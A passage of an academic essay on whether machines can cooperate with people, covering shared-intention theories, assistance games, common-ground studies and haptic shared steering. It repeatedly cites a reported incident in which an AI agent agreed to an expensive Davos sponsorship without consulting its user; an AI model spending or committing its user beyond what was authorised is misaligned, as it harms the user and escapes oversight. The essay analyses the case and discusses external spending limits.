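Someone who denies the first premise can adopt Salomone-Sehr's account, on which cooperation requires only that activities interlock to serve a common purpose. An engineer can supply the plan and assign the machine its part, much as a choreographer does with dancers. But a conveyor belt also has a part in the factory's plan, and hardly anyone would say it cooperates with the workers. Anyone who adopts this account therefore needs a rule about which machines count as agents.

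Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, suggest that a machine is an agent if it takes over some control of a situation by processing information and following rules that it can fail to meet. A hammer and a wind-up toy aren't agents in this sense, but an electric toy car programmed to steer differently in different circumstances is. This criterion excludes the simplest conveyor belts and includes lane-keeping systems. It probably includes thermostats too, so cooperation must require more than agency of this kind.

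Strasser and Wilby question two reasons for thinking that machines have no intentions. The first comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can have a single belief or desire by itself. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, you have to believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and many other things that fit together logically. This would exclude a machine whose states don't form such a system. Strasser and Wilby reply that it would also exclude infants and animals, who seem to take part in joint actions. It would also make child development hard to explain, they argue, because a child would have to jump from having no intentions to having a complete network of them. The second reason is Searle's claim that intentions are biological, like digestion. They answer that biological agency may be only one of several kinds.

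These replies are reasonable, but rebutting two arguments against machine agency doesn't show that machines have it. Strasser and Wilby propose only that, in a social interaction, we should treat an AI system as fully rational about means and as having no view about ends. They call this the AI-stance and place it between Dennett's design stance and his intentional stance. A navigation system fits this description well, because it may be far better than you at finding a route to Leeds but can't work out whether you should go.

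The Davos agent fits less well. It chose a means that defeated other things its user wanted, and it is hard to choose means well without weighing ends. Buying a sponsorship is a good way to get into a conference only if money doesn't matter. So an agent that can't compare ends shouldn't be treated as fully rational about means unless its task is so narrow that no other ends are involved. Strasser and Wilby restrict the AI-stance to the domain for which the designers built the system. That restriction worked for a chess computer, but a language-model agent that can write code, send messages and negotiate contracts doesn't have a clear domain.

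Employees get many of their goals from a manager and still pursue them, sometimes together, so it matters less than some suggest that machines get their goals from people. The important difference between employees and machines is that an employee can object to a goal or give it up.

The third way out is to say that cooperation comes in degrees. One can rate an interaction on two scales, one for the agents' behaviour and one for the thinking behind it. Two friends painting a house under a shared intention rate highly on both. A robot that passes parts to a worker at the right moment may rate nearly as highly for behaviour, and may get some way up the other scale if it represents what the worker is trying to build. It will rate lower if the worker can't hold it to a commitment, since commitments help a joint activity survive setbacks. These scales help to compare cases, but someone who accepts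 the first premise can agree with the robot's ratings and still say that nothing below a certain point is cooperation.

Schmidt and Loidolt sort interactions into four types, mainly by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether people have anticipated everything it might do.

| Type | Common goal | Whether people fully anticipate what the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | None, though each side takes the other's activity into account | Either way |
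| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Yes |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | No |
| Social partnership | May take the form of any of the other types | Depends on what kind of beings the partners are |

They reserve the word "coordination" for cases without a common goal, so cooperation requires a common goal by definition in their scheme. Hoc's pilot and controller, who make each other's work easier while wanting different things, would only be coordinating. This choice of vocabulary doesn't support either side.

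Their distinction between collaboration and cooperation has an odd result. Suppose two lane-keepers steer in exactly the same way, but one follows rules that an engineer wrote and the other uses a trained network that nobody fully understands. If both share the driver's goal, the driver collaborates with the first and cooperates with the second.

Schmidt and Loidolt illustrate the distinction with an imaginary solar-powered rover on an unexplored planet. The rover keeps taking a winding route through the shade. When scientists are about to overrule it, it sends a warning that the sunny route isn't the best one. Months later, they discover energy fields that make the shaded route more efficient. The rover has helped people understand something new, although it understands nothing itself. That is a good reason to value machines that can surprise us, but an unexpected thermometer reading can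 also lead to a discovery, and that wouldn't make the thermometer more cooperative.

Schmidt and Loidolt think that social partnership is possible only between conscious beings who can treat each other as more than a means. They allow that a machine in a collaboration has intentions, but only in the sense that it tends towards something. They note that robotics researchers nearly always model joint action on Bratman's theory, and suspect this is because rival theories require participants to have experiences. If they are right, the theory's popularity among engineers is weak evidence that it describes cooperation best.

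### Giving the goal to the pair

Perhaps the machine doesn't need a goal of its own if it belongs to a larger agent that has one. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and AI systems can form a single collective agent, even though the AI part isn't conscious, if they meet three criteria:

- Goal alignment: one set of goals guides all the parts.
- Functional complementarity: the parts have different abilities, and together they can do what none of them could do alone.
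- Stable interactivity: the parts keep adjusting to each other reliably over time.

The paper's example is a radiologist who looks for tumours with an AI system. She learns how far to trust its confidence levels and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Her feedback changes how the system processes later images.

One objection is that this makes agents far too large. A scholar who writes a paper with the help of a search engine would form a single mind with the search company's servers. The reply is that a part belongs to the agent only if it is built into how the whole processes information and the whole can't do without it. That excludes the search engine, which the scholar could replace with a library. But it may not exclude the screen the radiologist views her scans on, since she can't work without it. The paper needs to put more weight on mutual adjustment, which the screen doesn't provide.

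Another objection is that a machine can't understand people. A program that advises on prison sentences can count previous convictions, for example, but it can't appreciate a defendant's remorse. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that judges also infer remorse from outward signs, often with biases, and that people can act together without sharing each other's experiences. The second point is persuasive, since two removal men can carry a sheet of glass safely without knowing what the job feels like to each other.

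The criterion of goal alignment is more problematic. If the AI system has goals that can align with the radiologist's, the second premise of the argument is already in doubt, and the larger agent isn't needed to answer the argument. If the system has no goals, it isn't clear what is aligned with hers, except the purpose its designers gave it. According to the paper, people keep control over the larger agent's goals, which suggests that the goals belong to those people.

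It also gives the example of rescuers using drones in a flood, where the AI system departs from the agreed protocol to put evacuation first. The paper treats this as a sign of genuine agency. The agent that bought a sponsorship in Davos also departed from its instructions, but Heyneman didn't approve of the change, whereas the rescuers presumably would. So flexibility isn't enough, because a machine also has to depart from the plan in ways that its partners would accept.

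### The illusion of a partner and who pays for it

Yao thinks AI agents produce only a "functional illusion" of the shared cooperative activity Bratman describes. They look like partners because they adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep going over a long exchange, but they have no commitments and can't take part in common knowledge. The danger is that users will believe in the partnership and so hand over more decisions and check less.

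The incidents support the claim that a machine can fail to behave as a partner, but not the claim that a machine partner is only an illusion. The Davos agent failed to fit its plan to its user's. A human assistant who bought the sponsorship would have failed in the same way, however sincere his commitment. An agent that had stopped to ask would have behaved as Bratman's conditions require. Whether it would still have been only an illusion of a partner depends on whether there is more to a commitment than the part it plays in what an agent does. A functionalist would deny that there is, and none of the incidents tests this.

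Yao uses Bratman's conditions to work out who should be liable when something goes wrong, and mostly compares agents with people whom the law already knows how to deal with:

- When a user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor. A client isn't usually liable for a contractor's methods, so a company that let its agent agree to large payments without asking may be liable instead of the user. A user who knowingly gave the agent authority to pay shares the fault.
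- When a person acts on an agent's advice, the agent resembles a consultant. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Yao would place more of the fault on the developer if a system presented such cases as real, and more on the lawyers if it warned them to check.
- When an agent abandons the user's objective, it resembles an employee who goes off on business of his own. The user is no longer liable, and the developer is liable for a defective product.

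A contractor or an employee who strays from assigned work can be sued, but an AI agent can't, so Yao assigns the agent's share of the liability to the company that built or deployed it. The comparison with contractors doesn't justify this step. Yao also gives a better justification, which is that the company could have designed the agent to ask before doing anything expensive or irreversible.

Köhler reaches much the same result without referring to joint plans. Someone who sells guard dogs must train them properly and warn buyers about the risks, and a handler must keep the dog away from bystanders. Makers and users of AI systems have similar duties. A court could therefore decide the Davos case without settling whether the agent was cooperating.

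Strasser and Wilby suggest that an AI system might bear some moral responsibility within a limited domain, while people who can't predict it or react in time bear less. They admit that it makes little sense to blame or forgive a machine, and nobody knows how to punish one. They mention liability insurance as a possible answer, but a person or company would have to pay the premiums. Assigning part of the blame to the machine seems risky because it could reduce what people owe to the victim.

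### Whether managing interference avoids the problem

The argument also applies to Hoc's definition of cooperation, even though that definition doesn't mention shared intentions. It requires each agent to strive towards goals and to try to manage interference in a way that makes the activities easier. If machines can't strive or try, they can't cooperate in Hoc's sense.

The first requirement is easy to meet. Hoc requires each agent to have a goal for its own task, and an internal state that steers the machine's behaviour seems to be enough for that. A purpose that somebody gave the machine wouldn't be enough by itself, because a hammer has a purpose too. If it were enough for an observer to ascribe a goal to the machine, cooperation would depend on the observer. A driver who finds it useful to think of the lane-keeper as wanting something would be cooperating with it, while an engineer who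 predicts its movements from the circuit diagram wouldn't.

It is harder for a machine to try to make someone else's activity easier. In the earlier example of a driver who moves over to pass a cyclist, one lane-keeping system gives way because its motor is too weak to resist her. It has no state that represents what she is doing, so it isn't trying to help her. Another system estimates from her grip and steering that she means to move over, compares this with its own path, and reduces its force to lessen the conflict. Because this second system has a state that specifies less conflict and acts when there is too much, it is trying to manage the interference by Köhler's test.

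A thermostat can't adjust its work to suit a person's, because it registers only the temperature and not what the person is doing. If someone opens a window, it turns the heating up, and its activity and theirs interfere. A language-model agent can do much more than the lane-keeper, since it can ask what the user is trying to do and whether a step would get in the way. The Davos agent could presumably message its user before it agreed to the price.

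A critic can repeat the original argument with "trying" in place of "sharing an intention". The argument would then be that only something with intentions can try, machines have none, and so no machine manages interference in the way that Hoc requires. Hoc's supporters would have to defend a functionalist view of trying, just as Nyholm has to defend a functionalist view of intending, but they have less to defend. They need the machine only to detect that its activity is interfering with the driver's and to act to reduce the interference, and an engineer can check whether it does. They don't need it to intend that it and the driver do something together, to owe her anything, or to know that she knows what it intends.

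## Building machines around a shared goal

An engineer who accepts that cooperation requires a shared goal has to give the machine the same goal as its user, but the design depends on what "shared goal" means. If it means a shared intention, the machine and the user must commit to the goal together, and each must be able to rely on the other's commitment. If a common payoff is enough, the engineer can write one scoring rule for both of them and leave commitments out.

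### Joint persistent goals

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) used formal logic to define a team's commitment to a goal. They start with an example of two drivers in convoy, where Alice leads and Bob follows until he knows his way home. They suppose that each intends to do this as long as the other does, and that both know it. Alice then realises that she has forgotten where Bob lives. She can't lead him home, so she gives up the goal and speeds off, and the arrangement doesn't require her to tell him.

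The convoy can break up even if nobody has given up. For example, Bob might pull over because his car is making a noise, and Alice might drive on because she assumes he now knows the way. Even if Alice would stop, Bob may not dare to pull over in case she misunderstands. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions can't hold a convoy together, even when everyone knows about them.

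Their solution begins with a single agent. Alice has a persistent goal *p* if:

1. she believes that *p* isn't true yet,
2. she wants *p* to become true at some point, and
3. she goes on wanting this until she believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that her reason for wanting it no longer holds.

This definition can't be extended to a pair just by replacing what Alice believes with what Alice and Bob mutually believe. The pair would then have to keep the goal until both believed it was impossible. If Alice found this out first, she would have to drop the goal while Bob still believed it was possible, so the pair could not keep it as the definition requires.

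Levesque and colleagues therefore introduce a weaker state. Alice has *p* as a weak goal, relative to Bob, in any of these circumstances:

- She doesn't believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- She believes that *p* is true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.
- She believes that *p* will never be true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.

Alice and Bob have a joint persistent goal *p* if they mutually believe that *p* isn't true yet and that they both want it to become true. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it will never be true, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

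Suppose again that Alice realises she doesn't know the way. She stops wanting to lead Bob home, so they no longer have a joint persistent goal. But they don't yet mutually believe that the goal is impossible, so she must still have it as a weak goal. She can only do so by wanting Bob to know, so she has to signal to him. The same reasoning applies to Bob when he recognises his own street. Levesque and colleagues prove both results, and suggest that this duty to signal explains why contracts usually ask for something that one party can show to the other.

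A goal may also become pointless, for instance if Bob decides to spend the night at a friend's house. The 1990 definition lets the pair agree to cancel the journey, but until they do, Bob must keep a goal he has no use for. Later versions of the theory let him drop it, with the same duty to tell Alice.

The theory assumes that partners can always communicate eventually. It doesn't cover a convoy in which Alice has lost sight of Bob and neither has a phone, unless they agreed beforehand on a time after which each may give up.

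A rival theory, SharedPlans, concentrates on the plan. Levesque and colleagues thought Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's early version had the same weakness as the first convoy, since one partner's private discovery could undo it. In a later version, a group has a complete shared plan when its members agree on the steps, someone intends to carry out each step and knows how, and everyone intends that the others succeed. People rarely have all of this when they begin. Two cooks can start on the soup before deciding who will make dessert, as long as they are committed to settling it. They can also buy the bread from a baker who knows nothing about the dinner.

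*Robots that Work in Collaboration with People* describes how Hoffman and Breazeal built joint intention theory into a robot, Leonardo, in the early 2000s. Leonardo worked with a person to switch coloured buttons on and off. It couldn't speak, so it pointed to itself to offer to take a step and nodded when it registered that a task was complete. When the person moved a button out of its reach, it looked at the button, then at her, and held out its arms for help. If she pressed a button while it was busy with another, it glanced at hers and gave a small nod.

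Leonardo's gestures are a simple, programmable way to fulfil the duty to tell a partner about success or failure. But a machine can fulfil this duty without sharing a goal. A delivery company's software can warn you that your parcel will be late even if nothing in it represents your getting the parcel as a goal, because the programmers only had to know which events matter to customers.

A defender of the goal requirement can answer that programmers can't list every such event in advance, but a machine that has the goal can work out that a flooded road matters. That is a good reason to represent the user's goal in the machine, but it doesn't by itself give us reason to think that the machine and the user must be jointly committed to it.

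### One payoff that only the person knows

In joint intention theory, both partners know what the goal is. In practice, the user of a machine often knows what she wants and the machine has to find out. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation as a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works out what someone is trying to achieve from what she does.) Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. An assistance game has these elements:

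- a set of possible states of the world, *S*
- the actions open to the human, *A*ᴴ, and to the machine, *A*ᴿ
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a quantity θ that describes what the human wants, which she knows and the machine doesn't
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both of them receive
- initial probabilities for the state and for θ
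- a discount factor γ

The person and the machine both try to maximise the same discounted sum of rewards. The machine can't calculate its reward without θ, which represents what the person wants, so it does better if it learns θ.

Suppose a kitchen robot is helping a woman who wants either soup or salad, and it initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Preparing the right vegetables is worth 10 to both of them, and preparing the wrong ones is worth −10. The robot can also ask her, which always gets the right answer but lowers the payoff for both by 1 because it interrupts her. Guessing has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, while asking has a payoff of 10 − 1 = 9.

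The robot can also watch. Say the woman picks up a large bowl, which she would do 80% of the time if she wanted salad and 20% of the time if she wanted soup. The probability of salad rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Preparing salad is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the robot should still ask. If the probability of salad is *P*, preparing salad is worth 20*P* − 10, which is more than 9 only if *P* is above 0.95. Three independent signs as strong as the bowl would raise *P* to about 0.98, and the robot should then prepare the salad without asking.

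The calculation is only as good as the robot's model of the woman. If she is emptying a cupboard to clean it, seeing her take out three bowls in a row will make the robot almost certain of something false, and it will stop asking questions when one would have helped.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, which they applied to a building game based on Minecraft. The assistant helps a user build a structure without being told which one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, far too many to consider one at a time the way the kitchen robot considers soup and salad.

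AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts what the user will do next and what rewards the assistant's own actions would bring. The assistant then searches for actions that should turn out well given its uncertainty about the goal. AssistanceZero did better in the building game than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without such a search. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

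This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while it is still learning what someone wants. But the user of a building game wants a definite arrangement of blocks that affects nobody else. An assistant that deals with other people on its user's behalf also faces mixed-motive situations, where sharing the user's payoff isn't enough.

### Common ground and the basic compact

Even a machine that knows a person's goal may not know what she has noticed, what she expects it to do next or how to get her attention. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) developed a theory of these matters from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. They say that in a joint activity, people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on what the others do. Two authors who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are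 only working in parallel.

People in a joint activity enter into what Klein and colleagues call a basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep the coordination going. It commits them to putting aside some short-term goals, repairing misunderstandings and giving notice before they drop out. In the convoy, Alice drives more slowly than she would by herself and ignores a complicated short cut. To coordinate well, people also need:

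- Interpredictability: each can predict what the others will do, and tries to be predictable.
- Common ground: they have knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and rely on.
- Directability: each can deliberately change what the others are doing when conditions change.

Common ground lets people understand each other with few words. In one of the paper's examples, a senior anaesthetist returns to an operation, looks at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart is beating fast. The junior anaesthetist answers that this is better than slow. The senior can gather from this reply that the heart rate had dropped and that the junior's treatment has raised it slightly too much.

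Cockpit software has caused trouble by lacking this kind of understanding. In a simulator study that Klein and colleagues discuss, pilots entered height limits for their descent, and air traffic control then moved them to the parallel runway. The pilots and the software had the same target runway throughout, but when the pilots entered the new runway, the software deleted the height limits. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. A human colleague would have known that the limits still applied. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to stop the aircraft breaking the limits.

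The theory only partly supports the requirement of a shared goal. Klein and colleagues say that a machine must understand and accept the team's joint goals to be a team player. But they criticise definitions of coordination that refer to a common goal, because drivers on a motorway coordinate with almost no common goal except protecting themselves. They also allow the basic compact to serve people's separate long-term goals. So it seems that people must agree to adjust their goals somewhat to one another's, which they can do while still wanting different things.

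In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into a basic compact, though some might one day take part as a young child does. Language models have since made it possible to test how well people and machines build common ground in conversation. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) did this with a puzzle in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. A helper sees a pattern of four tiles, and a worker with 24 tiles, many of them similar, has to recreate it from the helper's messages. Forty people each played one role, with GPT-4.1 in the other. Half of the helpers could see the worker's board.

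The pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the board. They didn't get better over the four puzzles, even though the same tiles kept coming up. In earlier experiments, human pairs who couldn't see each other's work talked more to make up for it, but the pairs in this study didn't. They asked for and offered fewer corrections when they had no shared view.

The messages suggest why. One person asked GPT-4.1 whether she had placed a tile correctly. It replied that it couldn't see her board and went on to the next instruction. Another person told it to turn a tile 90 degrees, and had to repeat this for the same tile in the next puzzle. People adapted more than the model did, for example by adopting its identification numbers for the tiles.

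The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings concern GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken. They also compared their results with older research on human pairs instead of testing pairs themselves. But the task was to build one particular pattern, so different goals probably don't explain the failures.

Researchers can also ask people how cooperative a machine seems. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for this in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. They tested them with 409 people, who played a card game, checked facts with a chatbot or used a route planner for electric cars. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale draws on joint activity theory. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 6, including one about whether the partner made its goal clear. The Teaming Perception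 Scale covers whether the pair felt like a team and how much each partner contributed.

Ratings of the partner's cooperativity correlated strongly with ratings of its competence (0.74 on average), so a partner may seem cooperative simply because it is good at the task. Attig and colleagues also dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner could tell that it and the participant had different approaches to the goal, because it fitted poorly with the others and people were unsure how to answer it. Dropping it may be reasonable in designing a questionnaire, but it removes a question about the kind of clash over procedures that arose between air traffic controllers and their computers.

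### Writing the goals down

The person in an assistance game knows exactly what she wants, but real users often don't. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. People also revise their goals as they work, sometimes because of what an AI system has just shown them.

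Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose keeping an explicit record of a person's goals that both the person and her AI systems can consult. Each entry can cover seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The answer to "why" links a goal to the larger goals it serves, and the answer to "how" links it to smaller ones. If a woman asks for a summary of a report and the record connects her request to a client meeting on Thursday, the system can write for the client and leave out the internal budget.

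The record also shows whether the user stated a goal or the system guessed it. A guess stays provisional until she endorses it. One reason to involve her is that, in one study, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals, even though the AI-written ones were equally relevant and better formulated.

The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiment. Molinaro and colleagues note that a system mostly has evidence of what someone has already done, while goals are about the future. They add that constant requests to confirm a goal would be a burden, and that employers could use the record to monitor their staff.

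They also warn that a system may have an accurate record and still not act on it. By Köhler's functionalist test, the record is one of the machine's goals only if the machine acts when the world doesn't match it. Otherwise the record is just information about the user, which can still help the user and the machine cooperate, as a common frame of reference does in Hoc's account.

### When a shared goal isn't enough

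Two players who can't communicate each choose one of the same ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. The players have a common payoff, and each knows this.

If both players pick at random from the nine better levers, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both choose the odd lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Compromising doesn't help much. If each chooses the odd lever half the time and otherwise picks at random from the nine, they average

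0.5² × 0.9 + 0.5² × 1/9 ≈ 0.25

So strangers should choose the lever that pays less, because it is the only one they can both single out.

A machine that practises with a copy of itself can easily learn to choose one of the other nine levers instead. The two copies may happen to match on the fourth lever, get a perfect score of 1 rather than the odd lever's 0.9, and go on choosing it. But another pair, trained separately, may have settled on the seventh. If each pair's choice was arbitrary, machines from different pairs will match only one time in nine on average, which is no better than picking at random from the nine and much worse than choosing the odd lever.

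The calculation assumes that nothing else distinguishes the nine levers. If the levers were in a row, many people might choose the leftmost one, and a machine that knew this could earn 1 with them. A single message would also solve the problem. Klein and colleagues list agreement, convention, precedent and salience among the ways people coordinate, and any of these could pick out a lever without changing what the players want.

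Attig and colleagues studied a more realistic version of this situation using the card game Hanabi. Players can't see their own cards and have to build sequences together using a limited number of hints. They win or lose as a pair. Ninety-four students played two rounds with another student, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the first program. The table gives the students' average ratings, out of 6.

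| | Human partner | Program with rules from human play | Program that learned with the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| The student's own contribution (part of teaming perception) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students learned whether each partner was human after playing but before rating it, which may have raised the human scores. This can't explain the large gap between the two programs, since both were machines. The ratings don't measure game results, but Attig and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs trained with a single partner made more mistakes and lost more games when they played with others. A program based on human play has a better chance of giving hints that a stranger understands.

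The Teaming Perception Scale also includes statements about putting the shared goal ahead of one's own. In the Hanabi study, these statements fitted badly with the rest of the scale. Attig and colleagues suggest this was because the players had an identical goal and so had little to put aside. Even with this identical goal, the students rated one program far below the other.

The lever and Hanabi examples are evidence against expecting a machine to cooperate with people just because it was trained to maximise a common payoff. They don't refute the goal requirement, because it only requires a shared goal to be necessary for cooperation, not sufficient.

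A shared goal also doesn't determine what a machine may do to reach it. In a case reported in 2026, an agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship at Davos while still pursuing the task its user had set. Klein and colleagues describe limits that people can set for a machine and change as it works. Separate software enforces these limits, so a faulty machine can't exempt itself. A spending limit of this kind could have stopped the Davos agent without changing its goal.

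## Building machines to coordinate without a shared goal

A spending limit on an AI agent works whatever the agent is trying to do, and an engineer who accepts the coordination view will look for more features like it. Cooperating agents, in Hoc's sense, try to manage interference so that the work gets easier. A cooperative machine therefore has to detect when it and a person are getting in each other's way, signal what it is about to do, and then give way or object. People also have to be able to predict and correct the machine. The machine may need to estimate what a person is about to do, but it needn't adopt the person's goal.

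### Two parties on one steering wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a driver and an automatic controller turn the same steering wheel at the same time, each affecting the other through it. The lane-keeping system that tugs at the wheel when the car is beside the cyclist is a simple example. The main alternative is traded control, in which driver and controller take turns.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment on traded and shared control, with manual steering as a baseline. In the traded condition, the automation stops steering completely once the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, about as much as a 100-gram weight hung from the side of the wheel. It gradually takes over again after the driver's torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. In the shared condition, the driver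 and the automation can apply torque at the same time.

With traded control, the driver passing the cyclist would feel no tug, but she would also get no warning through the wheel if she moved over without noticing a car beside her. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) reports that design guidelines commonly agree that people should interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority. Haptic shared control can in principle provide both.

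A simple model shows what happens when driver and controller aim at different angles. Treat each as a spring that pulls the wheel towards its own angle, with a torque that grows with the distance. Say the driver aims at 10 degrees with a stiffness of 3, and the controller aims at 0 degrees with a stiffness of 1. The wheel settles at the angle θ where the two torques cancel:

3(10 − θ) + 1(0 − θ) = 0

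This gives θ = 30/4 = 7.5 degrees. If they were equally stiff, the wheel would settle halfway, at 5 degrees.

The driver gets most of the steering angle she wants, but she has to push against the controller to get it. At 7.5 degrees, they each apply 7.5 units of torque in opposite directions. To hold the wheel at 10 degrees, she has to push as if she were aiming for about 13.3, against 10 units of torque from the controller. If the controller's stiffness drops to 0.2, the wheel settles at about 9.4 degrees and the opposing torques fall to about 1.9 units each.

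The choice of stiffness therefore matters. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) calls the stiffness around the controller's desired steering input the "Level of Haptic Authority", and notes that designers usually keep it constant. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) varies the controller's authority instead. In its simulations, the controller yields when the modelled driver holds the wheel firmly, and takes over to avoid an obstacle when she holds it loosely. Taking over seems sensible if the driver has dozed off, but yielding is less sensible if she is gripping the wheel hard because she is frightened.

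A designer can also cap the controller's torque. In a simulator experiment with 15 men, *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) set the cap at 5 newton metres so that the driver could always override the guidance. If one unit of stiffness in the example is 1 newton metre per degree, this cap moves the wheel from 7.5 to about 8.3 degrees, where the driver also applies 5 newton metres.

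### Detecting a conflict

To give way at the right moment, a controller has to register that the driver is resisting it. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes a method that uses only the torques and the car's sideways movement. For each party, it averages torque times sideways speed over a short period ΔT:

w = (1/ΔT) ∫ τ(s) ẏ(s) ds

Here τ is the party's torque and ẏ is the car's sideways speed. The result, w, is positive if the party pushes the way the car is moving and negative if it pushes the other way. For example, if the car moves left at 0.5 metres a second while the driver applies 4 newton metres to the left and the system applies 1 to the right, w is 2 for the driver, who is leading, and −0.5 for the system, which is resisting her.

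| | Driver pushes the way the car is moving | Driver pushes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| **System pushes the way the car is moving** | Driver-led and cooperative | System-led |
| **System pushes the other way** | Driver-led and uncooperative | Neither leads, and momentum or the wheels' tendency to straighten moves the car |

Wada counts the two parties' intents as consistent when both push in the direction the car is moving. This uses the word "intent" loosely. The driver may be steering left to avoid a pothole while the system steers left because the car has drifted from the middle of the lane, and a second later they may steer in different directions.

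Opposing torques can be useful too. If a tired driver drifts towards the verge, the system can help by resisting, which Hoc calls mutual control. A system that always yielded to resistance would not help her. A controller therefore can't determine from the forces alone whether interference is good or bad, and also needs information about the road.

### Different paths and different manoeuvres

*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulates two kinds of conflict between an assistance system and a computer model of a driver who has to overtake. Either the two have planned different manoeuvres, or both plan to overtake but on different trajectories.

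The spring model suggests why this distinction matters. If the driver and the system both aim to pass an obstacle on the left, one at 10 degrees and the other at 6, an angle in between will probably work. But if the driver aims at 10 degrees to pass on the left and the system aims at −10 degrees to pass on the right, equal stiffness gives 0 degrees, and the car drives straight into the obstacle even though each has adjusted smoothly to the other.

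A defender of the goal requirement can say that the driver and the system must agree on which side to pass the obstacle before they can cooperate. The system could also hand control to the driver, as in traded control, without itself aiming to pass on the left. That would prevent the collision, though the driver would then be passing the obstacle by herself.

Wada cites a framework by Flemisch and colleagues with three such levels. The strategic level covers the route, the tactical level covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the operational level covers the movement of the wheel. Shared control in its narrow sense belongs to the operational level, while cooperation can extend to all three. A fourth layer, which spans the others, covers communication about the cooperation itself, as when a driver tells her car to intervene less.

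Under the framework, a driver and a system can share control of the wheel while cooperating very little towards goals, but shared control works well only if they also cooperate on manoeuvres and routes. Its marks of a cooperative machine include compatible goals and values, predictability, and ways to settle conflicts. Compatibility is a weaker requirement than a common payoff, since a driver who wants to arrive early and a system that limits her speed may still have compatible goals. The framework is a conceptual proposal, so it doesn't by itself show how much agreement drivers and machines need.

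Overtaking is a natural way to study the question in a simulator, because a system that keeps the car in its lane opposes a driver who wants to leave it. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) used it to study assistance that depends on whether the driver or the system is leading and whether the two agree. Participants drove along a straight road at a fixed 60 kilometres an hour. In one scenario they overtook three times in about 1,200 metres, which takes just over a minute, and in another they overtook six times in about 7,500 metres.

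*Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports a simulator study in which eighteen people made double lane changes, both while attentive and while distracted. They drove with no guidance, guidance of fixed strength, or guidance that adapted to electrical activity in their forearm muscles. Adaptive guidance produced a lower workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane than fixed guidance or none, whether or not the driver was distracted. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed guidance, and they completed the manoeuvre relatively quickly with it.

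This is some evidence that a machine helps more if it adjusts to the driver in real time. But the sample was small, and the guidance was presumably meant to produce the same lane changes the drivers wanted, so the experiment doesn't show how well adjustment works when goals differ. Errors also matter less in a simulator than on a road. Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024) studied shared control in an emergency manoeuvre in *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, and they think shared control still needs further demonstration in real-world conditions.

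Comparing shared with traded control tests two ways of dividing authority, but it doesn't test a machine built around a shared goal against one built only to coordinate. An experiment could do that with two steering controllers. One would estimate the driver's intended path and steer along it with constant stiffness. The other would keep to its own path but reduce its stiffness whenever the driver resisted. Each driver would use both, on roads where the first controller's estimate was sometimes wrong. The first would probably do better when its estimate was right, and the second would probably be safer when that estimate was wrong, but the experiment would have to show how large each effect was.

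### Coactive design

Steering is a narrow case, because both parties act on a single object from moment to moment. Coactive design applies similar ideas to robots and software that do larger jobs with people.

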